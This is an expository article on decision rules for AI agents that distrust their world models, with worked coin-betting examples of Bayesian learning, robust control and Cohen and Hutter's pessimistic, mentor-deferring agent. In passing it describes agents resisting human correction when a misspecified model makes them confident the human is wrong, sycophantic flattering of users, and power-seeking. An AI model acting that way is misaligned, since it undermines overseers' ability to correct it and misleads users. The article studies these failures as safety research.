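# Should a safe AI agent fear that its own world model is wrong?

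## Why an agent might distrust its own world model

A world model is an agent's probabilistic account of what will follow from each action it could take. An agent that plans uses its model to estimate how well each action is likely to turn out, then takes the one with the best prospects. The plan can be no better than the model, and outside board games and similar closed settings, the model nearly always leaves something out. Some researchers therefore propose building agents that treat their models as approximations and give up some expected reward in exchange for protection against the models' errors. Economists have studied decision rules of this kind since the late 1990s, and researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have developed their own. Both groups often write that the agent "fears" its model is wrong, meaning that when it chooses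 an action, it gives weight to what would happen if some other model were true.

The term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators among its uses. An agent may also have a world model that nobody built into it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent's results stay close enough to the best possible on a wide enough range of simple goals, the agent must have learned to predict its environment accurately. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to settings with hidden information and chance, and describes the original framework as a finite, fully observable world in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Capable agents still have reason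 to distrust their world models. No error is permanent in a world where every state remains reachable, but permanent errors matter most for safety. The theorem also infers accuracy from success at tasks, so it gives little assurance about situations in which the agent has yet to succeed.

### A Bayesian agent and a coin

The textbook agent starts with a list of models and a prior, which weights each model by how plausible the agent considers it. After each observation, it applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. It calculates the expected utility of every action under every model, averages across the models using the current weights, and takes the action with the highest average. In symbols, this is the action a that maximizes Σ μ(q) · E_q u(a, y), where μ(q) is the weight on model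 q, y is the outcome and u is utility. Hansen and Sargent (2020), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, call such models "structured" because the people who write them keep them simple and base them on prior ideas about how the world works.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example of how this agent goes wrong. A coin is flipped in each round, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The true probability of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only two models, one where it is 0.9 and one where it is 0.4. It initially gives each model a probability of 0.5.

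The agent's two models initially average to a 0.65 chance of heads, so it values a bet on heads at 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and takes it. Heads is the right bet, with a true average gain of 0.2. As the agent learns, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.9 model by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each tail multiplies the odds in favor of the 0.4 model by 0.6/0.1, or 6. The agent switches to tails once it gives the 0.4 model a probability above four-fifths. A tail on the first toss is enough to cause the switch.

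*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the statistical literature, calls a set of models correctly specified if one of them generated the data, and misspecified if none did. The coin agent's set is misspecified because 0.6 is not on the list. Many theorems about learning assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, an assumption alignment researchers call "realizability".

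What a Bayesian comes to believe when realizability fails depends on relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a true distribution p and a model q it is

R(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

The result, in units called nats, is the average amount per observation by which the truth out-predicts the model on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two agree and infinite when the model rules out something that can happen. Swapping p and q generally changes the answer, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For Lanzani's coin the sums are short:

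- From the truth to the 0.9 model: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats.
- From the truth to the 0.4 model: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.08 nats.

As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states Berk's 1966 theorem, an agent whose actions do not affect the data ends up with its belief concentrated on the models that minimize relative entropy from the truth. Here the 0.4 model has the smaller relative entropy, by 0.23 nats a round. After twenty rounds with twelve heads and eight tails, a typical run, the odds in its favor are about 100 to 1.

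| Model's probability of heads | Relative entropy from the truth | Best bet under the model | Average gain the model predicts | Average gain in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.31 | Heads | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | Tails | +0.2 | −0.2 |

So the agent ends up betting tails forever. It expects to win 0.2 a round but loses 0.2 a round, when it could have lost nothing by not betting. The model that fits the data better leads to the worse bet, and Lanzani concludes that good statistical fit does not guarantee good decisions.

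After 100 tosses, the favored model predicts about 40 heads, but the agent has seen about 60, roughly four standard deviations too many. A human gambler would probably notice the mismatch, but Bayes' rule does not test for it. The rule only compares the models with one another and divides a fixed total of belief among them, so the best of a bad list can approach certainty while its predictions keep failing. The agent's predictions were better early on, when it was undecided. With 60 percent of its belief on the 0.4 model and 40 percent on the other, it would put the chance of heads at exactly 0.6, the correct value. Further learning moves its prediction away from 0.6, because Bayes' rule concentrates belief on the single best model and the truth lies between the two.

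More data makes things worse in this example. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but usually does not remove the effect of a misspecified model. One repair he reviews is to raise each model's likelihood to a power below one, so that the agent updates its beliefs more slowly. This guards against overconfidence, but with a power of one half, the coin agent would still make the same losing bet after reaching odds of 100 to 1 in about forty rounds instead of twenty.

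The coin example works only because its list of hypotheses is so short, and adding 0.6 to the list would fix it. For an economy or a building full of people, nobody knows which missing hypothesis to add, and a list long enough to be sure of containing it may be too long to compute with. Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

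In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models* (2013), the economist Lars Peter Hansen separates three sources of uncertainty, all of which the coin agent faces at once. Risk remains even when the agent trusts a model completely. If the 0.4 model is right, the next toss may still go either way, at known odds. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model on the list is right, and so about how much weight each deserves. A Bayesian deals with ambiguity by choosing a prior and averaging, which is how the coin agent arrived at 0.65. Misspecification is the possibility that every model on the list is wrong. No prior can express this possibility, because the weights must sum to one over a list that omits the true model.

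Specialists have had trouble distinguishing the last two. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent treat ambiguity as doubt about the prior and misspecification as doubt about the likelihoods, the probabilities that each model gives to outcomes. They argue that the well-known axioms other theorists proposed as a foundation for Hansen and Sargent's earlier work on misspecification actually describe doubt about the prior. The distinction matters for an AI agent because the two doubts call for different protection. An agent that is unsure which of its models to trust can guard against the worst of them. In the coin example, the worst case for a bet on heads is the model that puts the chance of heads at 0.4, and the worst case for a bet on tails is the model that puts it at 0.9, so an agent that checked each bet against both models would not bet. But this check can fail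 when all the models are wrong. If both models had put the chance of heads below one half, the agent would have bet on tails and lost money on a coin that favors heads.

A wrong model is not always dangerous. Hansen considers it specious to criticize a model merely for being wrong, since models are deliberate simplifications. He thinks critics should instead show that the model missed something essential to the question. If the coin came up heads 45 percent of the time, the agent's list would still be misspecified and its belief would still settle on 0.4, but its bet on tails would earn 0.1 a round.

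### When the agent's actions shape its evidence

An agent's wrong model can go uncorrected because most agents see only the consequences of what they do. Lanzani gives the example of a taxpayer who can earn 1 or 2 units of income. The average tax rate is a quarter at the lower income and a half at the higher, and the extra work reduces the taxpayer's payoff by 0.4. Earning 1 unit is therefore better, since it leaves 0.75 rather than 0.6. But the taxpayer believes that there is a single flat rate. While earning 2 units, they see a rate of one half, assume it would also apply to 1 unit, and value the lower income at only 0.5. They therefore keep earning 2 units and never observe the lower rate that would correct their belief. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the action is best given the belief, and the belief is the best available fit to the data that the action produces.

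Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this analysis to AI. Their example of such a trap is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. A system whose model of people doesn't distinguish approval from accuracy will flatter them, and the approval it receives will seem to confirm its model. They report that six families of language models behaved as the theory predicts. This gives the theory some support, but its main result assumes a Bayesian learner that eventually acts optimally on its beliefs, and behavior alone cannot establish that a language model is one. Instead of having the agent hedge, they would design its set of beliefs so that unsafe actions could never look optimal. The designers would need to know in advance which actions are unsafe and which beliefs would lead to them.

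### Two traditions of hedging

Robust control began in engineering, and Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into macroeconomics, where a central bank must set policy using models it knows are simplified. In their early work, the decision maker has one reference model and considers many unspecified alternatives that are close to it in relative entropy. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) describes a decision maker who fears that the data come from a statistical perturbation of that model, and recasts the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the perturbation. The decision maker judges each action by its worst case, with a penalty that gives far-fetched alternatives less weight. The opponent serves to reveal where a plan is fragile, and the decision maker need not believe that nature is hostile. Later work replaced the single reference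 model with a set of structured models, and *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) supplied axioms under which fear of misspecification is separate from aversion to ambiguity.

The alignment tradition starts from a different worry, that a designer cannot list every bad outcome in a complex environment and so cannot simply forbid them all. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) therefore defines an agent that holds many world models, plans for the worst of the more probable ones, and sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, a human or trusted policy that acts on its behalf. The aim is to keep a powerful agent from trying something new and disastrous. Unlike Hansen and Sargent, Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. In Hansen's terms, their agent hedges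 against ambiguity but avoids misspecification, because its set of models can be large enough to include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this general version is intractable.

### What "safer" can mean

Researchers who call a hedging agent safer may have any of three properties in mind, and an agent can have one without the others.

One is a guaranteed floor on results. Lanzani calls a rule ε-safe if, whatever the truth, the agent's long-run average payoff is at most a small margin ε below the best payoff it could have guaranteed against every possible outcome. In the coin example, the agent can guarantee 0 by staying out, so the Bayesian agent, which averages −0.2, fails for any ε below 0.2. This standard is modest. A long-run average ignores any finite number of bad rounds, so an agent could meet the standard and still cause a catastrophe.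 The standard also measures results by the agent's own utility, which may omit harm to other people.

Alignment researchers care more about preventing a single catastrophe, and by "safer" they mean that the agent causes no unprecedented harm. Cohen and Hutter ask that if an event has never happened, the agent be very unlikely to cause it, even if the agent's designers could not have described it beforehand. This standard allows familiar losses, so the coin agent could keep losing bets forever and still meet it.

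The remaining property is acceptance of human correction, which means that the agent leaves a decision to a human when the human wants to make it, including the decision to switch the agent off. Cohen and Hutter's mentor falls short of this because the agent decides when to ask. It asks when it estimates that the mentor might do much better, or when its own worst case offers no reward, and the probability that it asks falls toward zero over time. Correction is hardest to accept when the agent's model implies that the human is mistaken, and a misspecified model can make the agent very confident of this. Suppose someone who knew the coin told the Bayesian agent to bet heads. The agent would expect to lose 0.4 a round by complying, when it would actually gain 0.4.

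## How a robust-control agent chooses

Once the coin agent has settled on a 0.4 chance of heads, it bets on tails and makes no allowance for error in the 0.4. Robust control adds the allowance. The agent keeps 0.4 as its reference model, the single model from which it measures deviations, and considers how badly the bet could go if the true chances were somewhat different. The rule, known to economists as the multiplier criterion, values an action a at

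V(a) = min over p of { E_p u(a, y) + (1/λ) R(p‖q) },

where q is the reference model, p can be any probability distribution over outcomes, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy of p from q. The agent takes the action with the highest V.

The two terms pull against each other. Shifting probability toward bad outcomes lowers the expected utility, but it also moves p away from q and raises the penalty. The concern parameter λ sets the rate of exchange between them, since each nat of distance from the reference model adds 1/λ units of utility. When λ is close to zero, even small deviations carry a heavy penalty, and the agent behaves almost like an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. A large λ makes deviations cheap, so the agent guards against models far from its own. (Hansen and Sargent write θ for 1/λ, and Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues use the letter λ for that same reciprocal, so in their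 formulas a low λ means more fear.)

### The closed form

The minimum runs over every possible distribution, but it has an exact solution. Let Z = E_q exp(−λu), and define a new distribution

p*(y) = q(y) exp(−λu(a, y)) / Z.

Substituting p* into the definition of relative entropy gives R(p‖p*) = R(p‖q) + λ E_p u + ln Z. Dividing by λ and rearranging,

E_p u + (1/λ) R(p‖q) = −(1/λ) ln Z + (1/λ) R(p‖p*).

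The left side is the quantity to minimize. On the right, only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the worst-case model, and the value of the action is

V(a) = −(1/λ) ln E_q exp(−λu(a, y)).

The worst-case model multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by exp(−λu), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ equal to 1, if one outcome is 3 units worse than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 20. An outcome with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the worst-case model, however bad it is.

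The formula uses only an average under the reference model, so the agent doesn't have to search through alternative models. Computing it takes little more work than computing ordinary expected utility.

The formula also describes an agent that trusts q completely but dislikes risk, and so maximizes the expected value of −exp(−λu). Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, point out that other economists had used the same adjustment without considering robustness. Someone who watched only the agent's bets on the coin could not tell whether it distrusted its model or disliked risk.

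### The hedge applied to the coin

Under the reference model, a bet on tails wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 1 with probability 0.4, so Z = 0.6e^(−λ) + 0.4e^λ. Staying out pays zero under every model, so its value is zero at every λ. The bet matches that value when Z = 1. With x = e^λ, this becomes 0.4x + 0.6/x = 1, whose solutions are x = 1, which means no concern at all, and x = 1.5. The agent therefore stops preferring the bet once λ reaches ln 1.5, about 0.405. At that point the worst-case probability of heads is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6.

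| Concern parameter λ | Worst-case chance of heads | Value of betting tails | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | +0.20 | Bet tails |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | +0.05 | Bet tails |
| 0.405 | 0.60 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.27 | Stay out |
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.56 | Stay out |

When λ is 0.3, heads is already more likely than tails under the worst-case model, and a bet on tails would lose about 0.10 a round on average. The agent still bets on tails because the penalty adds back about 0.15, which outweighs that loss. It discounts the worst case rather than acting as if that model were true.

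In Lanzani's example, the worst-case chance of heads at the threshold equals the true chance by coincidence, not because the agent has learned anything about the coin. For any even-money bet, the worst-case model at the point of indifference swaps the chances of winning and losing, so a 0.6 chance of heads becomes 0.4. If the agent had settled on the 0.9 model instead, it would have kept betting on heads until λ reached ln 9, or about 2.2.

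The hedge saves the agent 0.2 a round, but it never leads to the profitable bet on heads, because that bet loses 0.2 on average under the reference model and concern about error lowers its value further. If the model is right and the chance of heads is 0.4, a bet on tails earns 0.2 a round, and an agent with λ above 0.405 gives that up. More evidence doesn't change this while λ stays fixed, so the agent would still stay out after ten thousand tosses with 40 percent heads.

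In return the agent gets a guarantee. Because V(a) is a minimum over all models, every model p satisfies

E_p u(a, y) ≥ V(a) − (1/λ) R(p‖q).

Hansen and Sargent use a version of this bound to explain what the penalty achieves. V(a) is a conservative estimate of how the action performs if the reference model is right, and 1/λ limits how quickly performance can fall as the true model gets further from the reference model. Raising λ lowers V(a) but also lowers that limit. For the bet on tails with λ at 0.405, V(a) is zero. The true coin is 0.08 nats from the reference model, so the bet can lose at most 0.2 on average, which is exactly what it loses.

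### The malevolent opponent

In the game version of the rule, the agent plays against an opponent that economists often call a malevolent "nature". The opponent picks a different model for each action. For example, it raises the chance of heads if the agent bets on tails and lowers it if the agent bets on heads. No single belief about the coin could include both, so the agent's worst cases could not all be beliefs about the same world. Hansen and Sargent call the minimizing player "fictitious, a computational device".

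The device is more informative when a plan has many steps. At each step, the agent replaces the expected value of the next state with its worst-case value, including the penalty, and the opponent can make its distortions depend on what has already happened. Hansen and Sargent apply this to Laurence Ball's small model of an open economy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output stable. They compute one rule for a bank that trusts the model and two robust rules for banks increasingly concerned that it is wrong, then test all three as the economy departs further from the model. The first rule does best when the model is right, but the robust rules do better as the errors grow. The test favors the robust rules, however, because its errors are worst-case distortions of the kind they were designed to withstand.

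The exercise also shows that the trusting rule leaves the economy vulnerable to slow, persistent swings. Ball's model treats each period's shocks as independent, so the opponent does the most damage by making them persist. The robust bank responds by adjusting interest rates more aggressively. Hedging can therefore mean acting more strongly. The coin agent hedges by doing nothing only because staying out is perfectly safe.

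The opponent is not useful if it has too much freedom. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent take up the statistician Irving Good's 1952 proposal that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its least favorable prior is reasonable. We can check the coin example in a similar way. When λ is 2, the worst case is a 0.97 chance of heads, but an agent that has seen 60 heads in 100 tosses has little reason to plan around that.

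### Several structured models

Most agents have more than one model worth taking seriously. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues extend the criterion to a set Q of structured models. Around these lie "unstructured" models, which have no scientific motivation and serve only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. The penalty on an unstructured model depends on its distance from the nearest structured one:

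V(a) = min over p of { E_p u(a, y) + (1/λ) min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Swapping the order of the two minimums makes this easy to compute. The agent applies the closed form to each structured model and takes the lowest value. When λ is zero, the rule becomes maxmin over Q, so the agent picks the action whose worst expected result is best.

Lanzani keeps the hedge around each structured model but averages the results, using the agent's current belief μ as weights:

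V(a) = Σ μ(q) · min over p of { E_p u(a, y) + (1/λ) R(p‖q) }.

Suppose the coin agent gives equal weight to two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.3 and 0.4, while the true chance is still 0.6. Both models favor tails, so neither a Bayesian nor a maxmin agent has a reason to hesitate.

| How the agent combines its models | Hedge against error in each model | When it stops preferring a bet on tails |
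|---|---|---|
| Average | None | Never |
| Worst model | None | Never |
| Average | Relative-entropy penalty | λ ≥ 0.626 |
| Worst model | Relative-entropy penalty | λ ≥ 0.405 |

The penalty lets the agent consider a coin that favors heads, even though no structured model describes one. The averaging agent stops betting only at a higher level of concern, because the 0.3 model, which makes the bet look better, still counts for half of the total.

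The rules also differ in how they respond to evidence. With the original pair of models, 0.9 and 0.4, an agent that guards against the worst structured model declines to bet at every λ, and evidence doesn't change that unless the agent drops a model from the list. The averaging agent shifts its weight to the 0.4 model as the tosses accumulate and ends up choosing like the single-model agent, with the same threshold of ln 1.5, or about 0.405. If someone adds the true value of 0.6 to a list that held only 0.4, the averaging agent eventually learns it and, if λ is below 0.405, bets on heads and profits. The worst-model agent never bets, because heads loses under 0.4 and tails loses under 0.6.

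In a 2021 draft, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove the general version of this result: if the penalty stays fixed, enlarging the set of structured models never raises the value the agent places on its best available action. They caution that a richer set might also justify less fear of misspecification, in which case the penalty should change too and the result could reverse.

When the agent averages over its models, it is unclear what the weights mean, because the agent suspects that none of the models is true. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues suggest reading each weight as the agent's belief that the model is the one closest to the truth. Barring ties, exactly one model is closest, so the weights can still sum to one.

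### What the axioms separate

The coin examples suggest that doubt about which model is right and doubt about all of them are separate attitudes. To show this formally, Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues give the decision maker two rankings of actions. The "mental" ranking places one action above another only if it does at least as well under every structured model, after hedging for error in that model. This often leaves actions unranked. In the original coin example, heads does better than staying out under the 0.9 model but not under the 0.4 model, so the mental ranking leaves that pair unranked when λ is small. The "behavioral" ranking determines actual choices, so it must cover every pair.

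Two axioms connect the rankings. Consistency requires the agent to follow the mental ranking wherever that ranking compares the options. Caution requires the agent to take a sure outcome over an uncertain action unless the mental ranking places the uncertain action at least as high. Caution makes the agent judge each action by the worst structured model. Without it, the agent could combine the models in other ways, including Lanzani's average. The agent's dislike of not knowing which model is right therefore affects its choices when it fills the gaps in its mental ranking.

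Fear that all the models are wrong enters earlier, in the mental ranking itself, even when the agent has only one model and there are no gaps to fill. This fear makes the agent violate independence, the axiom that mixing two actions with the same third action should not change their order. Suppose the agent has a single reference model of 0.4 and λ is 0.3. The agent accepts a bet on tails that wins or loses 1, which it values at 0.05, but refuses one that wins or loses 2, which it values at −0.19. In expected utility, the smaller bet is equivalent to a half chance of playing the larger bet and a half chance of staying out, so under independence the agent would accept both or refuse both. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that requiring independence only for mixtures with sure outcomes is enough to eliminate the fear of misspecification and reduce their rule to plain maxmin.

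Because the agent is sensitive to stakes, a designer who multiplies all its utilities by ten must divide λ by ten to keep its choices the same. A value of λ is therefore meaningful only once the utility scale is fixed. An agent that can choose its stake will also tend to shrink a bet before abandoning it. For example, at the threshold of 0.405, where the full bet on tails is worth nothing, a half-sized bet is still worth 0.05.

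The main criterion separates the two attitudes in theory, but a designer can adjust only one of them because caution fixes the dislike of ambiguity at its extreme. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore describe a broader rule with a second parameter for the fear that the prior over models is wrong. The rule approaches the worst-model version as that fear grows without limit, and Lanzani's rule as it disappears. If both fears disappear, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) likewise uses one relative-entropy penalty for errors in the agent's predictions and another for errors in its prior.

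Lanzani derives his version from different axioms. His agent obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of independence, when it bets on which model fits best or has been told which one does. It may violate the principle when it bets on outcomes without that information. Another axiom requires the agent to be equally concerned about misspecification whichever model fits best, which is why a single λ applies to all of them. This assumption is convenient but hard to defend when some models have been tested much more than others.

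### What the axioms leave to the designer

The axioms determine the form of the rule but not what goes into it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues treat the set of structured models as a given part of the decision problem. They prove that once the utility function is fixed, the agent's preferences determine a unique measure of distance between models. This result would help an economist infer the distance from someone's choices, but a designer building an agent has no such choices to start from and must pick both the distance and λ.

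Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also consider replacing relative entropy with the Gini index, a distance based on squared differences. With a single reference model, the value of an action is then its expected utility minus λ/2 times the variance of its utility. This formula holds as long as the variance penalty never causes a better payoff to lower the action's value. In the coin example, the λ at which the agent stops preferring the bet on tails rises only slightly, from 0.405 to 0.417.

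The two distances, relative entropy and the Gini index, can lead to very different choices when an action carries a small risk of disaster. For example, an action might gain 1 unit with probability 0.999 and lose 20 with probability 0.001. With λ at 0.405, the worst-case model under relative entropy raises the chance of the loss to 83 percent, and the agent values the action at −3.4. Under the Gini index, the worst-case chance of the loss is about 1 percent, and the agent values the action at 0.89. One agent refuses an action that the other takes, although they share the same reference model, utilities and λ. Both rules satisfy the axioms, so the designer must decide on other grounds how heavily a small chance of a large loss should count.

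## Planning for the worst plausible world model

Robust control discounts each feared model according to its distance from the reference model. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead ranks complete world models by their probability given its experience and prepares for the worst of those above a cutoff. It ignores models even slightly below the cutoff and doesn't favor the more probable models above it, so a barely plausible model that makes the cutoff can determine the agent's choice.

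At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world model ν gives the probability of the next observation and reward, and this probability may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent can therefore consider worlds that change over time and never return to the same situation. Much of the earlier work on robust planning assumed a fixed list of states and approximate knowledge of how likely each move between them was. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent could gain this knowledge only by exploring, and would have to observe every failure state that a robust plan should avoid.

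### From ranking to plan

The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) on each world model in a countable set and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then plans in four steps:

1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
2. It works down the ranking, adding models to its robustness set (the models it guards against) until their combined weight exceeds β, the pessimism level.
3. For each policy, meaning a rule that fixes an action for every possible history, it computes the expected reward under each model in the set and keeps the lowest figure. Cohen and Hutter call this the policy's pessimistic value.
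4. It picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

In symbols, the agent solves

max over π of min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν),

where π is a policy, M_β is the robustness set, and V(π, ν) is the total future reward that π can expect in world ν. The total discounts later rewards and is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Once the set is fixed, this is the maxmin rule from the previous section. The difference is that evidence now determines which models are in the set.

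Suppose an agent has four world models and is choosing between its usual plan and a new one.

| World model | Current weight | Value of the usual plan | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.8 |

A Bayesian agent would average over all four models, value the new plan at 0.81 and the usual plan at 0.58, and choose the new plan. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.85 would also choose it, because models 1 and 2 cover 0.90 of its belief and the new plan does better under both. With β at 0.95, the agent also considers model 3, which lowers the new plan's worst case to zero, so it keeps to its usual plan, whose worst case is 0.5. With β at 0.98, it considers all four models and both plans have a worst case of zero, so it lets its mentor decide.

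The cutoff also lets the agent stop guarding against a model. In the coin example, an agent that always guards against both the 0.9 model and the 0.4 model never bets. An agent that uses Cohen and Hutter's cutoff with β at 0.95, and has no mentor to ask, drops the 0.9 model once the odds against that model pass 19 to 1, which takes about thirteen tosses in a typical run. It then makes the same losing bet on tails as the Bayesian agent.

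### When the mentor takes over

Before each action, the agent decides whether to let the mentor choose. It keeps a second set of hypotheses, each a policy the mentor might be following, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. It samples one world model and one mentor policy in proportion to their weights, and calculates X, the value of following that policy in that world. It also calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy, and draws a random positive number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. The agent defers to the mentor if X is greater than Y + Z. It also defers whenever Y is zero, because every policy then earns nothing in its worst case.

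With β at 0.95 in the example above, Y is 0.5. If the agent draws model 1 and a mentor policy that would earn 0.9 there, X exceeds Y by 0.4, and the agent defers with probability 0.2. The comparison tends to favor the mentor, because the agent judges its own plan by the worst case and the mentor's by a single random draw. An agent that is unsure of its world will therefore often ask for help, even if its own plan is good. The noise Z can be arbitrarily small, so if the mentor has a lasting advantage, the agent will eventually ask for help. Z can also exceed 1, which is more than any possible advantage, so the agent sometimes acts for itself, unless Y is zero.

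Cohen and Hutter assume that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some small positive amount. As its models become accurate, the agent then finds at least one policy with a positive worst case, and the rule for Y = 0 applies only finitely many times. In a summary of their paper, Cohen adds that if the people providing the rewards broke this condition, the performance guarantees would fail but the safety guarantees would still hold.

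### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, which hold with probability one if the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses. First, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the mentor's, or exceeds it. Second, the probability that the agent defers to the mentor at step t falls to zero as t grows.

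The proofs rely on a lemma that if the true model has positive prior weight, every model in the robustness set eventually predicts accurately what will follow from the agent's own behavior. This is because every other model either comes to make the same predictions as the true model or loses its weight.

If the mentor could keep outperforming the agent by a fixed margin, the agent would keep asking for help with a probability that stayed above zero. It would see the results of the mentor's choices often enough to predict them accurately, first one step ahead, then two, then three. If the mentor's advantage came from those steps, copying the mentor would have the higher pessimistic value, and the agent would already be doing so. The advantage would therefore have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting would eventually shrink it below that margin.

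These results describe only the limit. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor, and they explain that traps (actions that do irreversible damage) make the usual kind of bound on total losses impossible in general environments. The agent may also keep deferring to its mentor indefinitely, even as the probability of deferral falls.

### The undetectable catastrophe

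The central safety result concerns an event E that has never happened. Formally, E is a set of histories that each end with an action, and it happens when the agent's history, including its latest action, belongs to the set. E might contain every history after which, in Cohen's example, everyone is probably about to be dead. The designers need only an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognize E. The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is then at most

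(1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here μ is the true world model, although earlier formulas used μ for the agent's belief. The true model's prior weight is w(μ), and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The bound falls to zero as β approaches one. Cohen and Hutter call this result the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem.

The proof uses a model called μ_E, which is identical to the true model μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The two models make the same predictions before E, so no observation made before then can favor one over the other. Each observation multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio of the weights stays at its starting value, w(μ_E)/w(μ), which is the constant c_E.

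The models outside the robustness set hold less than 1 − β of the agent's belief, so μ_E must be in the set whenever its weight exceeds 1 − β. Any policy whose next action would cause E then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent does not cause E, because it prefers any policy with a positive worst case and lets the mentor decide if there is none.

For this to work, μ_E must be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. If another program can check at each step whether E has just happened, and all the checks together stay within the limit, then combining the two programs produces μ_E.

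The same construction works for harmless events. For example, some model implies that all reward will end if the agent ever sends an email. The agent has no evidence against that model until somebody sends one and rewards continue. The agent can therefore respect precedents that nobody wrote down, but it may also defer constantly.

The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E, so the bound is informative only when 1 − β is smaller than that weight, which can require a β extremely close to one. The theorem gives each event its own bound, so although some β makes the agent safe enough for any given E, no single β works equally well for every event. Cohen notes in his summary that more complicated events require a higher β.

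The theorem applies to actions that cause E immediately. Cohen points out that taking an action that will probably lead to E later is itself an event, so the theorem can cover it too, but recognizing such an action may take more computation than recognizing E. The theorem also stops protecting against the agent repeating E once E has happened, and it does not restrain a mentor from causing E.

The probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take approaches one as β does, as long as a program within the limits can tell which actions those are. With high probability, the agent also gains nothing by causing an unprecedented event as a means to something else, because any policy that does so has a pessimistic value of zero. This addresses the worry that an agent might acquire power or resources because they help with almost any goal.

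### Why the true model keeps its weight

A run of misleading observations could still lower the true model's weight, w. The weight of μ_E is always c_E times w, so it would fall too, and μ_E could drop out of the robustness set. Cohen and Hutter show that this is unlikely by examining the reciprocal, 1/w.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the agent gives equal weight to the true model and to a model in which that probability is 0.4. The true model's weight is 0.5, so its reciprocal is 2. After heads, the weight rises to 0.6 and the reciprocal falls to 1.67. After tails, the weight falls to 0.4 and the reciprocal rises to 2.5. The expected reciprocal after the toss is 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2, the same as before.

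A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By Doob's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative martingale ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. If the inequality failed, a gambler could profit on average by buying a share of the martingale and selling it once it had risen by a factor of c, which is impossible in a fair game. In the coin example, the true model's weight has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever falling from 0.5 to 0.05, however many times the agent tosses the coin.

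Before μ_E can lose its place, the true model's weight must fall from w(μ) to (1 − β)/c_E, a drop by a factor of c_E · w(μ)/(1 − β). The chance that this ever happens is at most the reciprocal of that factor, which gives the theorem's bound. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, so the risk does not build up with each step. It holds for any policy the agent follows, but requires the true model to start with some weight.

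Cohen and Hutter suggest improving the bound by having the mentor control the agent for an initial period. The agent would then use its beliefs at the end of that period as its new prior, which could give the true model much more weight.

### Does the agent merely imitate?

An agent that never does anything its mentor would not do can still behave differently from the mentor. Cohen and Hutter wondered whether the two would become indistinguishable as β approached one, and they give an example in which this does not happen. The choice is between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives a reward of 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, for an average reward of 3/4. At every β, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above the mentor's share of one half.

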